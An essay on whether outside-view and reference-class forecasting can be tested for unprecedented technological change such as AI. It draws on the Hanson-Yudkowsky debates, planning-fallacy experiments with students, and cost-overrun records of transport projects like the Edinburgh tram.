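# Testing outside-view forecasts of unprecedented technological change: which datasets count as evidence

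## The outside view and the dispute over how to test it

Forecasters take the outside view when they predict a case from the outcomes of similar past cases and set aside the details of the case itself. They take the inside view when they reason from those details, such as a plan, a budget, or a model of what causes what. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky named the two approaches. Kahneman and Lovallo later argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique, neglect the statistics of the past, and so make forecasts that are too optimistic.

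Taking the outside view means finding out how similar cases went and expecting much the same. Experiments support this method for everyday tasks such as student assignments. Some people also use it to forecast changes that have few or no precedents, such as the arrival of machines more intelligent than their makers. Whether its success on assignments is evidence that it works for such changes is a question of transfer, the extent to which a method's success on one kind of question predicts its success on another. The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky have argued about this question since 2005, and much of their argument concerns what would count as a test.

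### Kahneman's curriculum team

The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's *Beware the 'inside view'*. In the 1970s he assembled a team to write a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of Friday meetings, the team had a detailed syllabus, a couple of chapters and some trial lessons. Kahneman asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

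He then asked Seymour Fox, an expert on curriculum development who had just given an estimate in the same range, how other teams had done after reaching a similar stage. Fox realized that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Of those that did finish, he could think of none that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. Asked how the present team compared, he rated it slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished the book eight years later. By then the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used the book.

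The teams in Fox's memory form a reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar to the one at hand. Reference class forecasting is the formal version of what Fox did. The forecaster states the class openly and predicts from the distribution of its outcomes. Kahneman concedes that Fox's survey fell well short of scientific standards, but he uses it for what he calls a baseline prediction, the prediction one would make knowing only a case's category. He then allows adjustment for the particulars of the case. For example, a team slightly below average should expect to do slightly worse than the class. More generally, a baseline is any simple rule, such as "no change" or "the trend continues", against which one compares forecasts. The average of a reference class can serve as one.

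Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's figures a fluke that should not count as evidence, though people often tell the story as proof that the outside view works. He argues for the outside view on general grounds instead.

### Scoring a forecast

A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Take the question of whether Kahneman's team would ever finish its book. Its members had not considered failing, which amounts to a probability of 1. Fox's reference class implied 0.6. The team did finish, so:

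Team: (1 − 1)² = 0

Reference class: (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16

The naive optimists score better on this question. But if the question were whether the team would finish within three years, and its members had put the chance at 0.9, they would score 0.81, because they did not finish in time. A forecaster who said 0.02, having noticed that no earlier team had needed less than seven years, would score 0.0004. Because the same case can give opposite results on two questions, a Brier score means little until one averages it over many cases. It also needs a baseline. Someone who answers 0.5 to every yes-or-no question scores 0.25, so a method that cannot beat 0.25 has shown no skill on such questions.

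It also matters when the forecast was made. Fox gave his figures before anyone knew the outcome, and checking them took eight years. A backtest is quicker because it applies a method to past data, using only what forecasters knew at the time. For example, one could take each team Fox remembered and use the record of still earlier teams to predict its outcome. But the person running a backtest usually knows how things turned out, and can choose a method, reference class or starting date that fits the outcome without noticing. Forecasts made in advance avoid this problem, but testing twenty-year forecasts that way takes twenty years, so most evidence about long-range forecasting comes from backtests or from old predictions that somebody later found and scored.

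### The exchange of 2005

*Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (Hanson, 2005) opened a discussion of the distinction in October 2005 on extropy-chat, a mailing list for people interested in radical technological change. Yudkowsky replied that no past situation resembled the arrival of AI closely enough to permit an outside view. He argued that the method needs data that are nearly independent and identically distributed, like repeated rolls of one die. He said that analogies to past events do not meet this requirement, and that people tend to pick them after deciding what the answer ought to be. He concluded that there was no outside view of when AI would arrive, and no way to put a date on it.

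Hanson saw no need for so strict a condition. He proposed a dataset of every case in which someone predicted an event and said that it was unlike any existing event. Researchers could count how often the predicted events happened and record how long they took to happen. Even with no other information about a new prediction of this kind, these records would give a useful estimate of how likely it was to come true and when. Researchers could also include other characteristics of the predictions in a multiple regression, which estimates the influence of several factors at once.

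Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, thought this could not be done. He argued that the outside view worked in the curriculum story because the reference class was obvious. Once somebody has posed a question, and perhaps has an answer in mind, that answer will influence which class looks relevant and which cases seem to belong to it. Hanson surely had some idea of what his dataset would contain when he proposed it, and one could instead take all predictions about technology, or all predictions by people whose names end in N. There was also no existing source in which to look up the cases, so someone would have to decide what counted, and would probably remember famous failures or famous successes depending on the thesis they favored. Yudkowsky declined to list what makes a class "obvious" because he thought people would argue in bad faith about every item on the list. For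 him, a real outside view requires that you can open a statistical paper, or ask an expert, and learn what happened the last dozen times someone tried pretty much the same thing.

Hanson replied within hours that one can do statistics on any set of items with any set of descriptions, and that bias enters when the analyst discards items because they would push the result in a particular direction. He also quoted a warning from the literature on the outside view that people will treat important problems as unique even when useful statistics are available. He argued that because the inside view is so often bad, even a crude outside view is typically a large improvement, just as simple linear formulas often beat experts' intuitions.

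Yudkowsky's objection is stronger against a reference class invented in the middle of an argument than against a careful version of Hanson's proposal. Researchers could write the inclusion rule first, draw predictions from a fixed archive, and have people who do not know the outcomes classify them. Membership would depend on whether the predictor said that nothing like the event had ever happened, which can be checked. These steps would not explain why researchers should use this class rather than the class of all technology predictions, which might well give a different number. Hanson's last argument relies on evidence that crude statistics beat intuition, but that evidence came from recurrent, fairly ordinary judgments. Citing it in a dispute about radical change assumes that the finding also applies there, which is part of what is in dispute.

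### Testing near and applying far

The argument resumed in June 2008, after Hanson published an outside view of a coming "singularity", an abrupt jump in economic growth, which he based on the few earlier jumps in the long-run record. Yudkowsky (2008) responded with an invented dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*. A character named Plato reasons that waking comes from sleep, so life must come from death. His opponent, Phaecrinon, points out that a candle burns down and does not relight itself the next day. Why should life resemble sleep and not a candle? Each man finds his own reference class self-evident, and neither has anything more to say to the other. Phaecrinon suggests that if they argued about what happens inside a living body, they would at least make claims that observation could settle.

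Phaecrinon also points out that engineers calculated a Moon landing before anyone had landed on the Moon. Plato has a decent answer, which is that engineers have a record of successful calculation, so we are using the outside view to decide when to trust the inside view. Yudkowsky also gives Plato the last word, a warning that two people who agree to argue about causes may end up agreeing on a mistake.

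Hanson (2008), in *Parsing The Parable*, protested that he had never called his outside view the only one or the best one, or said that it overruled every inside view. He thought the two approaches were typically about equally valuable. He granted that greater uncertainty makes reference classes more disputable, but added that it also damages inside views, because a modeler must guess at more parameters and leave out more factors. This seems right, and it means that the failure of the outside view on some topic does not show that causal reasoning does any better there.

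That autumn the two men debated AI at length on a shared blog, and *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts. In one post Yudkowsky sorted problems into three kinds. When people understand every part precisely, as with a Moon rocket, they can calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. When a problem has many causally similar precedents and people tend to be optimistic, the record of past cases predicts the outcome better than a detailed plan does. When the underlying causes have changed, he thought the record fails too, leaving only what he called the weak inside view, which is causal reasoning that yields vague, qualitative predictions, and only when the arguments lie heavily on one side.

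Such predictions are hard to test. A reader of *The Weak Inside View* (2008) complained that a prediction without a date can never turn out false, since its author can always say the event has yet to happen. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a problem but said he could not conjure up numbers he did not have. A prediction like "AI will at some point improve itself rapidly" cannot be given a Brier score until somebody attaches a probability and a deadline.

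Hanson set out his position on testing in a post of 3 December 2008, "Test Near, Apply Far". Companies often asked him whether prediction markets, in which traders bet on future events, could forecast distant topics. He said they could, but that distant topics were the wrong place to test whether such markets work. A good test needs many similar forecasts that resolve soon, and rival methods forecasting the same things. He extended the point to theories in general: "Far is just the wrong place to try new things." If someone proposes a new kind of matter to explain the voids in the distant universe, we should first ask where nearby we could find or make some. Concepts are easy to invent, so he favored applying to distant topics the ones that have already proved useful on near ones.

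In the comments, Yudkowsky asked how this advice would have handled the arrival of human intelligence, and which concepts anyone could have tested beforehand that would have helped predict it. Hanson replied that it was very hard to say what evidence would have been near to hypothetical observers who knew only the Earth's earlier history. He allowed that some possible observers might not have had enough evidence to do a decent job of predicting it.

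That is a real concession. Near tests can weed out methods that fail even on easy questions, and there is little reason to trust a forecaster with no record on short-range questions to answer long-range ones. But a method may pass every near test and still lack the concept that matters most. Forecasters can follow the advice when deciding where to begin. To estimate how accurate they will be at the far end, they need data in which the distance varies.

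### Reference class tennis

In November 2009, *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* (taw, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, discussed using reference classes to judge contrarian claims. In the comments, Yudkowsky remarked that many disputes end in "reference class tennis", in which each side names the class that supports its own conclusion. Another reader gave the example of a bear, which belongs both to land mammals, which are mostly harmless, and to carnivorous predators, which are mostly dangerous. In reply, taw said that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects and similar creatures, so that class is safer than land mammals, but that "animals bigger than me" is a worrying class.

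As a remedy, someone else suggested intersecting the candidate classes and using the smaller, more relevant class that results. This works well for bears. But when an event has few precedents, each intersection removes some of them, and there may be none left by the time the class is narrow enough to be relevant.

The thread's most useful exchange was about evidence. taw held that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect, and asked whether anything showed that Yudkowsky's weak inside view did better than chance. Hanson was also skeptical but said he would defer to systematic data. He was still asking for a dataset he had first proposed four years earlier: a list of past topics with dates, the view each style of analysis suggested at the time, and a present-day judgment of who was right.

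Yudkowsky's fullest statement, *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, followed in February 2010. It uses the stock example of a student who plans to hand in an assignment eight days early. The last three times, the student planned to finish nine or ten days early and finished only one or two days early. We predict one day early this time, without listening to reasons why this time will be different. Yudkowsky argues that this is sensible because we have already seen a number of past cases, they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other, and we have reason to think that much the same forces produced them all.

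Yudkowsky then compared this with Hanson's forecast about AI, which rests on four growth modes: animal brains, human hunters, farming and industry. The argument contains two claims. The first is that the next growth mode will resemble the last few. Yudkowsky found this interesting but did not accept it, because the cases differ too much. The second is that one should stop there, because further thought about how a self-improving AI would work is likely to make the estimate worse. The only evidence for this second claim is the example of the students and their assignments. Nothing in the history of farming or industry shows that people who reasoned about causes did worse than people who extrapolated.

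Yudkowsky compared three rival reference classes for a technological singularity to show how little the outside view constrained anyone. taw had classed belief in a singularity with beliefs in the coming of a new world, which had a supposed success rate of zero. Hanson had used the sequence of growth modes, which implied a much faster world economy. Yudkowsky said that if he had to pick a class, he would choose fundamental changes in how design gets done, which had two earlier members, the step from nonlife to life and the step from evolution's designs to human ones. That class suggests that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happens, one of the three can say afterwards that the event was similar to his examples all along.

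Hanson objected in the comments that he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had offered far more than one projection, so it was unfair to say he was trying to end the debate. Yudkowsky agreed that Hanson didn't usually do that, but maintained that the post in question had labeled further argument as showing off. The wider record supports Hanson. He had left room for debate in 2008, when he put the chance that his own series would fail to continue at between a quarter and a half.

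His other reply, which matters more for testing, was that inside and outside views form a continuum. Outside views use concepts close to the surface, whose value many people have already confirmed. Inside views use more internal concepts and longer chains of inference. He argued that concepts should be judged by how well grounded they are, and he asked Yudkowsky to look at the track record of other people who had reasoned with "intelligence" and "self-improving". If Hanson is right, "the outside view" is not a single method that one experiment could vindicate, and researchers can only test particular methods on particular questions.

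Yudkowsky expected a fair historical comparison to show that accuracy falls as the new case becomes less like the old ones, and that competent use of reference classes steadily loses ground to competent use of the weak inside view. He worried, though, that the choice of famous cases would bias the comparison. Data could refute his prediction, but testing it requires forecasts of both kinds on the same questions, across cases that range from routine to radical.

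The term has since become less precise. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complained that people now use "outside view" for many different practices, including extending a trend line, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, adjusting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and distrusting whatever sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, and he found that some people called one well-known model of AI timelines an outside view while others called it an inside view. He worried that practices with little evidence behind them benefit from the reputation of reference class forecasting, and he recommended replacing the term with more specific ones. Some readers thought this excessive, since a speaker usually makes clear which outside view is meant. But the complaint is sound for anyone weighing evidence, because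 a dataset in which straight trend lines stayed straight is evidence about trend extrapolation, not about whether a handful of historical analogies can forecast anything.

### What "unprecedented" can mean

"Unprecedented" needs the same treatment, because people apply it to at least three situations. In the mildest, an existing trend reaches a new level. Each generation of computer chips has been faster than any before it, but Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, made the next generation fairly predictable. Yudkowsky himself said in 2008 that he would not bet against someone who extended the trend to 2015.

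A new trend is a greater departure. The quantity is familiar but its rate of change is not, as when industry brought economic growth far faster than farming had. A forecaster can still use old records to decide what to measure and to find the starting level. The new rate can't be derived from those records unless earlier changes in the rate follow a pattern, as Hanson supposed they do.

The most radical possibility is a new causal process. Human engineers, thinking at human speed, produced Moore's law. Extending the trend past the point where much faster minds do the engineering assumes that it will continue unchanged after its cause has changed. Statisticians call a change in the process that generates the data a structural break, and records from before the break are a poorer guide to what follows. Yudkowsky's extreme example is the first molecule that copied itself, which no earlier trend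 could have revealed. He added that he might not have foreseen the consequences either, and might have expected the molecule never to spread beyond its tidal pool.

An event can be the first of its kind without involving new causes. The first Moon landing was unprecedented, but it relied on parts and physical laws that engineers already understood. So a forecaster's success at predicting "firsts" may not be evidence that they can predict the effects of new causes.

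The dispute raises four questions about any dataset offered as evidence. First, are its cases similar to radical change, and in which of the three senses? Kahneman's curriculum teams, despite their delays, were doing something that other teams had done before. Second, did the forecasters fix the reference class in advance, or did somebody choose it knowing the outcomes? Someone who chooses the class afterwards can produce nearly any record they like. Third, is there a baseline to distinguish skill from easy questions? Fourth, does the data contain a break? If nothing changed course, a method that assumes continuity had no opportunity to fail, so its good score doesn't show how it would perform when the causes change.

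## Experiments on when people finish assignments and errands

In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for the common mistake of expecting your own project to go to plan even though you know that most similar projects ran late. The experiments on this mistake are the evidence people usually cite for the outside view, but people who cite them often conflate two claims: that people are too optimistic about when they will finish, and that their past finishing times would predict better than their plans do. The evidence for the first claim is strong, but the evidence for the second is much weaker than its reputation suggests, and the best-known paper on the subject contains a counterexample.

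### Theses, school projects and chores

Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, reported five studies of psychology students. In the first, they telephoned 37 students who were finishing an honors thesis and asked when they would submit it. The course coordinator recorded the actual dates. The 33 students who submitted within the next two semesters had predicted an average of 33.9 days but took 55.5. The other four had still not submitted, so the true average error was larger. The researchers also asked for a date assuming that everything went as poorly as it possibly could, and fewer than half of the students finished by that date.

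A thesis is a large and unfamiliar job, so the second study used ordinary tasks. The researchers asked 104 students to name a school project and a task outside school, such as fixing a bicycle or cleaning an apartment, that they meant to finish within a week, though not everyone could name both. Telling some of the students that their accuracy would be checked did not change the bias, which suggests that they were not just trying to make a good impression. In the third study, 78 students thought aloud into a tape recorder while they predicted when they would finish a school project.

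| Task | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by the predicted time | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honors thesis | 33.9 | 55.5 | 29.7% | – |
| School project | 5.8 | 10.7 | 37.1% | 74.1% |
| Task outside school | 5.0 | 9.2 | 42.5% | 69.9% |
| School project, thinking aloud | 6.0 | 7.1 | 43.6% | 83.5% |

The recordings suggest why. About 71 percent of the students' thoughts were about how the work would go, 3 percent were about what might go wrong, and 7 percent were about past projects, mostly ones that had gone well. The students could remember being late when the researchers asked. But they attributed their own lateness to more temporary and specific causes than a friend's, so their past delays seemed to have little bearing on the next project.

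Although these forecasts were biased, students who expected to take longer than their classmates generally did. The correlation between predicted and actual days was 0.77 for the theses and 0.81 for the projects in the third study.

Later researchers have found similar underestimates in a wide range of personal, academic and work-related tasks, according to *Backward planning*, a paper on whether people predict better when they plan backward from the goal. But the finding does not hold for every kind of time estimate. *From Origami to Software Development* (Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, 2012) reviews research on predicted working times from psychology, engineering and management, including tasks where people overestimate the time needed. *Self-regulation of time* (2022) reports no agreement on whether people generally guess too low or too high.

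Part of the disagreement may come from mixing up how many minutes a task will take with the date it will be done. Buehler and colleagues' fourth study used a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the average student finished it almost a week after getting the instructions. Students weren't working on it for nearly all of that week, so a student could estimate the working time perfectly and still get the date wrong.

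A field study of surgeons found a similar split. In *The Planning Fallacy in the Orthopedic Operating Room* (Katt, Tawfik and colleagues, 2021), nine surgeons estimated their times for 759 cases over three months. They underestimated the total time in the room by 17.3 percent but did not underestimate the length of the operation itself.

### Do past finishing times predict better than plans?

To show that the outside view works, an experiment has to compare two forecasts of the same outcome, one based on the plan and one based on the record of similar past tasks. Showing that the plan was optimistic is not enough, because the forecast based on the record might be even less accurate.

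In 2002, Buehler, Griffin and Ross described a study of Christmas shopping. As *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* summarizes it, one group described where, when and how they would shop, and expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. Another group gave only a date, which averaged four days before Christmas. Both groups finished about three days before. Planning in detail therefore made the forecasts worse, and the other group was off by only about a day. Neither group forecast from past Christmases, so the study is evidence against relying on detailed plans but doesn't show how accurate forecasts based on past finishing dates would have been.

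The study of Japanese students comes closer to a test of the outside view. The students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked when they had finished similar work in the past, they said one day before the deadline. Their past experience was therefore a more accurate forecast than their plans, by about nine days. Yudkowsky used this result in *Planning Fallacy*, where he advised people to ask how long similar projects had taken and ignore whatever is special about their own. He wrote that the answer will sound hideously long, but "This answer is true. Deal with it." He limited this advice to projects broadly similar to earlier ones.

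The computer tutorial met that condition about as well as anything could, and there the advice would have failed. Buehler and colleagues gave 123 students either one or two weeks to do the tutorial, and the computer recorded when they finished. The researchers divided the students into three groups:

- A control group simply predicted when they would finish.
- A "recall" group first described when they had finished similar short assignments, and the researchers asked them to keep this in mind.
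- A "recall-relevant" group also worked out the date on which they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and wrote a plausible story, based on past experience, of how that could happen.

Recall alone made little difference. The control group predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8, and the recall group predicted 5.3 and took 6.3. The recall-relevant group predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, so its average bias disappeared. This happened because the exercise made enough students too pessimistic to offset those who were still too optimistic. The typical error did not shrink, at 1.9 days in the recall-relevant group and 1.8 in the control group, although people often cite the result as a success for the outside view.

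The recall-relevant group did not really forecast from the record either. The students said that they usually finished about 1.3 days before a deadline, which implies 5.7 days for those with one week and 12.7 days for those with two. They actually took 4.3 and 9.1 days. Their predictions, averaged over all three groups, were 3.9 and 7.9 days, much closer to the actual times. Buehler and colleagues point out that students who relied on their typical times would have been far too pessimistic.

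Plans were also better than past finishing times at predicting which students would finish earlier than others. Within each group, students' predictions correlated at 0.66 with when they finished, while their usual finishing times correlated at only 0.19. The researchers did not know why the students did this assignment so much earlier than their past ones. Perhaps an hour at a computer is easier to finish early than most schoolwork. If so, "short assignments with specific deadlines" was the wrong reference class, though it would have looked reasonable beforehand.

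*Belief in optimism might be more problematic than actual optimism* (2014) offers another possible explanation, that people underestimate future tasks because they misremember how long past ones took. It adds that correcting those memories is one of the few interventions that reduce bias and also improve accuracy. This is probably the best support in this literature for using records, but it applies only to accurate records of how long tasks took. According to *Knowledge of Previous Tasks* (2018), the usual account of the planning fallacy assumes that people already have this information and ignore it. If their memories are wrong, an outside view based on them will be wrong too.

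An outside view does better when it is based on how often students finish by the date they predicted, rather than on when they usually finish. In a separate classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students said that about 68 percent of their past projects had finished later than expected. This suggests that a new prediction has a 32 percent chance of being met. In the second and third studies, the actual rates at which predictions were met were 37, 43 and 44 percent, while students' average confidence ranged from 70 to 84 percent.

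As a rough calculation, suppose every student had stated the average confidence for that kind of task. The students' Brier scores would then be 0.37 for school projects, 0.32 for tasks outside school and 0.41 for the projects in the third study. A forecaster who always said 0.32 would score 0.24, 0.26 and 0.26, which is better by between 0.06 and 0.15. The advantage would probably be a little smaller in practice, because in the second study the more confident students were somewhat more likely to finish on time. This outside view beats the students because they are so overconfident. It is hardly better than answering 0.5 every time, which would score 0.25.

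### The deadline

Another problem with the Japanese result is that students had to submit their essays by the deadline, whether or not the essays were ready. If the faculty had announced a one-week extension three days before the essays were due, most students would presumably have finished just before the new date. So "one day before the deadline" may only show how people behave when somebody else sets the date, not how long an essay takes.

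Buehler and colleagues' data support much of this objection. In their second study, 62 students had school projects with outside deadlines an average of 12.9 days away. The students predicted they would finish in 5.9 days and took 11.0. Their finishing times correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82), but their predictions did so only weakly (0.23). The tutorial experiment is better evidence because the researchers assigned the deadlines at random. Students given an extra week took 4.8 days longer to finish the same hour of work.

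That experiment also shows how hard it is to choose what to extrapolate. With two weeks instead of one, students took more days to finish and also had more days left over, 4.9 rather than 2.7. The share of the available time they used was more stable, at 61 percent with one week and 65 percent with two. A forecaster who had seen only one-week assignments could not have known which of these quantities would carry over to two weeks, even though the change was small and the students, task and instructions were the same.

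The objection doesn't explain away the optimism, since the thesis students had no outside deadline and were later than anyone. But it limits what we can conclude from a stable finishing time, because the stability may last only as long as the deadline that produces it, and most inventions have no deadline. Even a bet can interfere. One reader of *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* pointed out that offering to bet a student that they will be late gives them a new deadline.

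### A two-level model of transfer

If the outside view had been clearly more accurate in every one of these experiments, how much more should we trust it on a completely different kind of question?

Yudkowsky compares forecasting a student's finishing time to drawing another ball from a barrel that has already produced many similar balls. We can extend the comparison to several barrels, each representing a class of question, such as student assignments or the cost of railways. The outside view's advantage in a class is the amount by which its average Brier score is lower than the inside view's. The advantage is negative if the inside view does better. It varies between classes around an overall average, with standard deviation T.

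Testing another thousand students would let us estimate the advantage for assignments very precisely, but it wouldn't help us estimate T, which measures how much classes differ, because we would still have only one class. A large experiment like this is strong evidence about the class it tested, and it is easy to mistake that for strong evidence about the method in general.

Now suppose that researchers have measured the advantage precisely in J classes, and use the average to predict a new class. The prediction can go wrong in two ways. The new class will differ from the true overall average, with variance T². The average of the J classes will also miss the true average, with variance T²/J. If the classes are independent, these variances add up, so the standard deviation of the prediction is:

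T × √(1 + 1/J)

This example uses invented figures. The average advantage is 0.10, which is in the range of the rough calculation for students. T is also 0.10, and J is 5. Nobody has measured T.

Standard deviation: 0.10 × √(1 + 1/5) ≈ 0.11

95% range: 0.10 ± 1.96 × 0.11, or about −0.11 to 0.31

The range includes a disadvantage as large as the average advantage. If the variation between classes follows a normal distribution, there is about an 18 percent chance that the outside view does worse than the inside view in the new class. Adding more classes helps only a little. With an unlimited number, the range would still run from about −0.10 to 0.30, because the new class could be unusual. With five classes, we would also have to estimate T from them, which widens the range to roughly −0.20 to 0.40.

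On the same figures, the outside view has an 82 percent chance of doing better, so somebody who knew nothing else about a new class should favor it. That probability does not justify treating the matter as settled and refusing to consider other arguments.

All of this assumes that the new class is drawn in the same way as the others, which is doubtful for radical technological change. Researchers choose questions that have many cases and quick answers, and radical change has neither. If the advantage shrinks as cases become less alike, as Yudkowsky expects, 0.10 is too high an estimate for the new class, though there is also an argument that it is too low.

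### Is overconfidence a general habit?

On this argument, the experiments show that people trust their own reasoning too much, even on familiar tasks whose results they can check within days. There is no obvious reason for the habit to be limited to essays and errands, and it could well be worse for questions about the distant future, where nothing corrects a mistake. Hanson wrote more generally, in the comments on *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, that people tend to rely too much on inside evidence compared with outside evidence. Another commenter went further and proposed a reference class of people thinking without clear feedback from everyday life. He noted that many clever people had made confident and mutually contradictory claims about the singularity, and he included himself among those who had said absurd things.

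In the model, this reply means that one cause operates in every class. The advantages would then differ less than we might fear, so T would be small, and they would be largest where feedback is scarcest. The reply is serious, and the confidence figures give it some support. Students who were 74 percent sure of finishing on time did so 37 percent of the time. *On the psychology of self-prediction* also describes people's mental pictures of future events as idealized and oversimplified, which should apply to much more than homework.

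But this optimism seems to depend heavily on whether people are predicting their own task or someone else's. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues gave 123 other students information about members of the control group and asked them to predict when those people would finish the tutorial. These observers predicted 8.5 days on average, whereas the people themselves had predicted 5.5 and took 6.8. Even observers who saw the other person's plans and nothing about their past record predicted 8.0. The observers were therefore too pessimistic, and no more accurate than the people doing the task. People who forecast a technology that others will build are in the observers' position, while the engineers building it are more like the students who predicted their own finishing times.

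A defender can reply that people can trust their own reasoning too much without being optimistic, and that the observers may have been just as sure of their pessimistic guesses. That is possible, but then the planning fallacy is no longer evidence that people generally have this habit, and researchers would have to measure confidence in other settings. In the same comment thread, a critic asked how far the findings on optimism extend and answered "not very widely".

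The part about feedback is also untested, because none of the five studies compared people who got feedback with people who did not. The students had years of experience with late assignments and were optimistic anyway, so a lack of feedback cannot have caused their bias. The surgeons in Katt and colleagues' study, however, improved with practice. Their average error on operating time fell from 13.6 to 10.9 minutes.

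If overconfidence is general and gets worse without feedback, it affects outside views too. Somebody has to choose the reference class, and for an event with few precedents nobody has checked whether that choice leads to good forecasts. General overconfidence is a good reason to give wider ranges with any method, but a weaker reason to prefer one method, and it does not determine how large a correction to make. When the thesis students imagined everything going badly, their average forecast rose from 33.9 to 48.6 days, much closer to the 55.5 they took. But the typical error of these forecasts was 23.2 days, compared with 22.6 for their ordinary guesses.

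## Cost and schedule records of large projects

Railway, dam and computer system projects also run late and over budget, and archives often hold both the planners' estimate and the final cost. Forecasters can therefore use documents instead of people's memories of past projects. Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of planning, used such records to develop the best-known formal version of the outside view. Governments have used it long enough for other researchers to check the results.

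### From past overruns to a budget

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg 2006) describes three steps for forecasting a project's cost. The forecaster first picks a class of finished projects, broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable, and then works out what share of them exceeded their budgets by each amount. Finally, the forecaster places the new project in that distribution and finds the uplift, the percentage to add to the estimate so that the risk of overspending falls to a level the funder accepts. A funder who accepts a 20 percent risk needs an uplift equal to the overrun that only a fifth of past projects exceeded.

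Flyvbjerg and the consultancy Cowi calculated uplifts for the British Department for Transport from 260 transport projects, including 172 roads and 46 railways. From August 2004, local authorities had to apply them when they asked the government for money.

| Type of project | Average overrun | Uplift for a 50% risk | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 20.4% | 15% | 32% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33.8% | 23% | 55% |
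| Railways | 44.7% | 40% | 57% |

A road estimated at £100 million would get a budget of £115 million or £132 million, depending on the risk. The procedure assumes only that cost overruns will be about as frequent and as large as in the past.

### The Edinburgh tram

The first practical use came in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the plans for Line 2 of the Edinburgh tram. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, started from a base cost of £255 million and added 25 percent for contingencies and optimism, which made about £320 million. Arup applied the rail uplifts to the same base cost:

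50 percent chance of staying within budget: £255m × 1.40 = £357m

80 percent chance: £255m × 1.57 = £400m

On these figures, the promoter's total was more likely than not to be too low.

By 2007 the Edinburgh tram scheme had changed. The business case for its first phase, from the airport to Newhaven, put the cost at £498 million, including a 15 percent allowance for risk that the planners were 90 percent certain would be enough. The tram overran by 52 percent in real terms, according to Flyvbjerg and Budzier's *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry* (2018). Arup's £357 million estimate was for a different route, so we can't score it against the final cost. But a 52 percent overrun is fairly ordinary for a railway, since half overran by more than 40 percent and a fifth by more than 57 percent. The planners' implied probability of 0.1 that the allowance would run out gets a Brier score of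 0.81. The rail class implied a probability above 0.5, which scores less than 0.25.

The planners had also used reference classes. In 2005 they classified the tram as standard civil engineering, a category for which their only evidence was three road schemes. They later noted that none of seven other tram and light rail projects in Britain and Ireland had overrun by more than 25 percent. So the class that looked most like the Edinburgh tram also misled them. Flyvbjerg and Budzier recommend using statistical tests to decide which types of project belong together. They found that light rail overruns resembled those of other railways, so limiting the class to light rail would have discarded useful data.

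The planners eventually dropped the uplift, arguing that their contracts would pass the risk to the builders. Flyvbjerg had produced the official uplifts, so he was not a neutral judge of this decision. But the planners were wrong when they said that their 90 percent allowance was larger than the official rule required. The allowance was £51.6 million, and the rule required £72.6 million.

### Tests on other projects

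A single tram project is weak evidence for reference class forecasting, which predicts a range of outcomes. Batselier and Vanhoucke (2016), in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*, compared it with two methods that project managers commonly use. Monte Carlo simulation runs a plan many times with random costs and delays, and earned value management extrapolates from the money spent and the work done so far. Reference class forecasting did best for both cost and time.

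That test used only one construction project, according to *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, November 2025), a review of 61 articles. Batselier and Vanhoucke tried four reference classes, ranging from all construction to the finishing of offices, and their method outperformed the others only when the class was similar enough to the project. Their later study of 23 projects, *Improving project forecast accuracy by integrating earned value management with exponential smoothing* (2017), combined earned value management with reference classes.

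*Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's major roadworks projects* (Flyvbjerg, Hon and Fok, 2016) compares the forecast and actual results of 25 projects and benchmarks them against 863 similar ones. The comparison measures how wrong past estimates were, but testing the resulting uplifts would require a new set of road projects. Hong Kong may also have needed less correction than most places. A paper for the Hong Kong Legislative Council reports that only about 10 percent of the city's public works projects needed extra funding, whereas Flyvbjerg and Budzier write that nine out of ten infrastructure projects overrun. Generous reserves in the approved budgets could also explain the difference.

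Other results in Cantarelli and colleagues' review are mixed:

- For 420 public buildings in Turkey, reference classes gave the best forecasts before the design stage, but regression and a related method did better afterwards.
- For 110 transport projects in Iceland, the existing method already worked well enough that there was little reason to change it.
- For the cost of dismantling nine American nuclear plants, traditional methods sometimes did better.
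- For 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank, using uplifted costs would have stopped some bad dams but also some good ones, with no overall economic gain.

The method seems to help most when the original estimates are badly biased and forecasters know little about the details. Forecasters of radical change also know few details, which favors the method, but they have far fewer comparable cases.

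### British overruns after the uplifts

Most of these tests are backtests. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, instead used budgets that planners had set in advance. Thirty-nine British transport projects approved after 2003 overran by 5 percent on average, compared with 38 percent for 50 earlier public projects. Of the later projects, 62 percent finished within budget, against a target of 50 percent. In the United States, where planners used Monte Carlo simulation without reference classes, 53 percent of 68 projects finished within budget, against a target of 70 percent.

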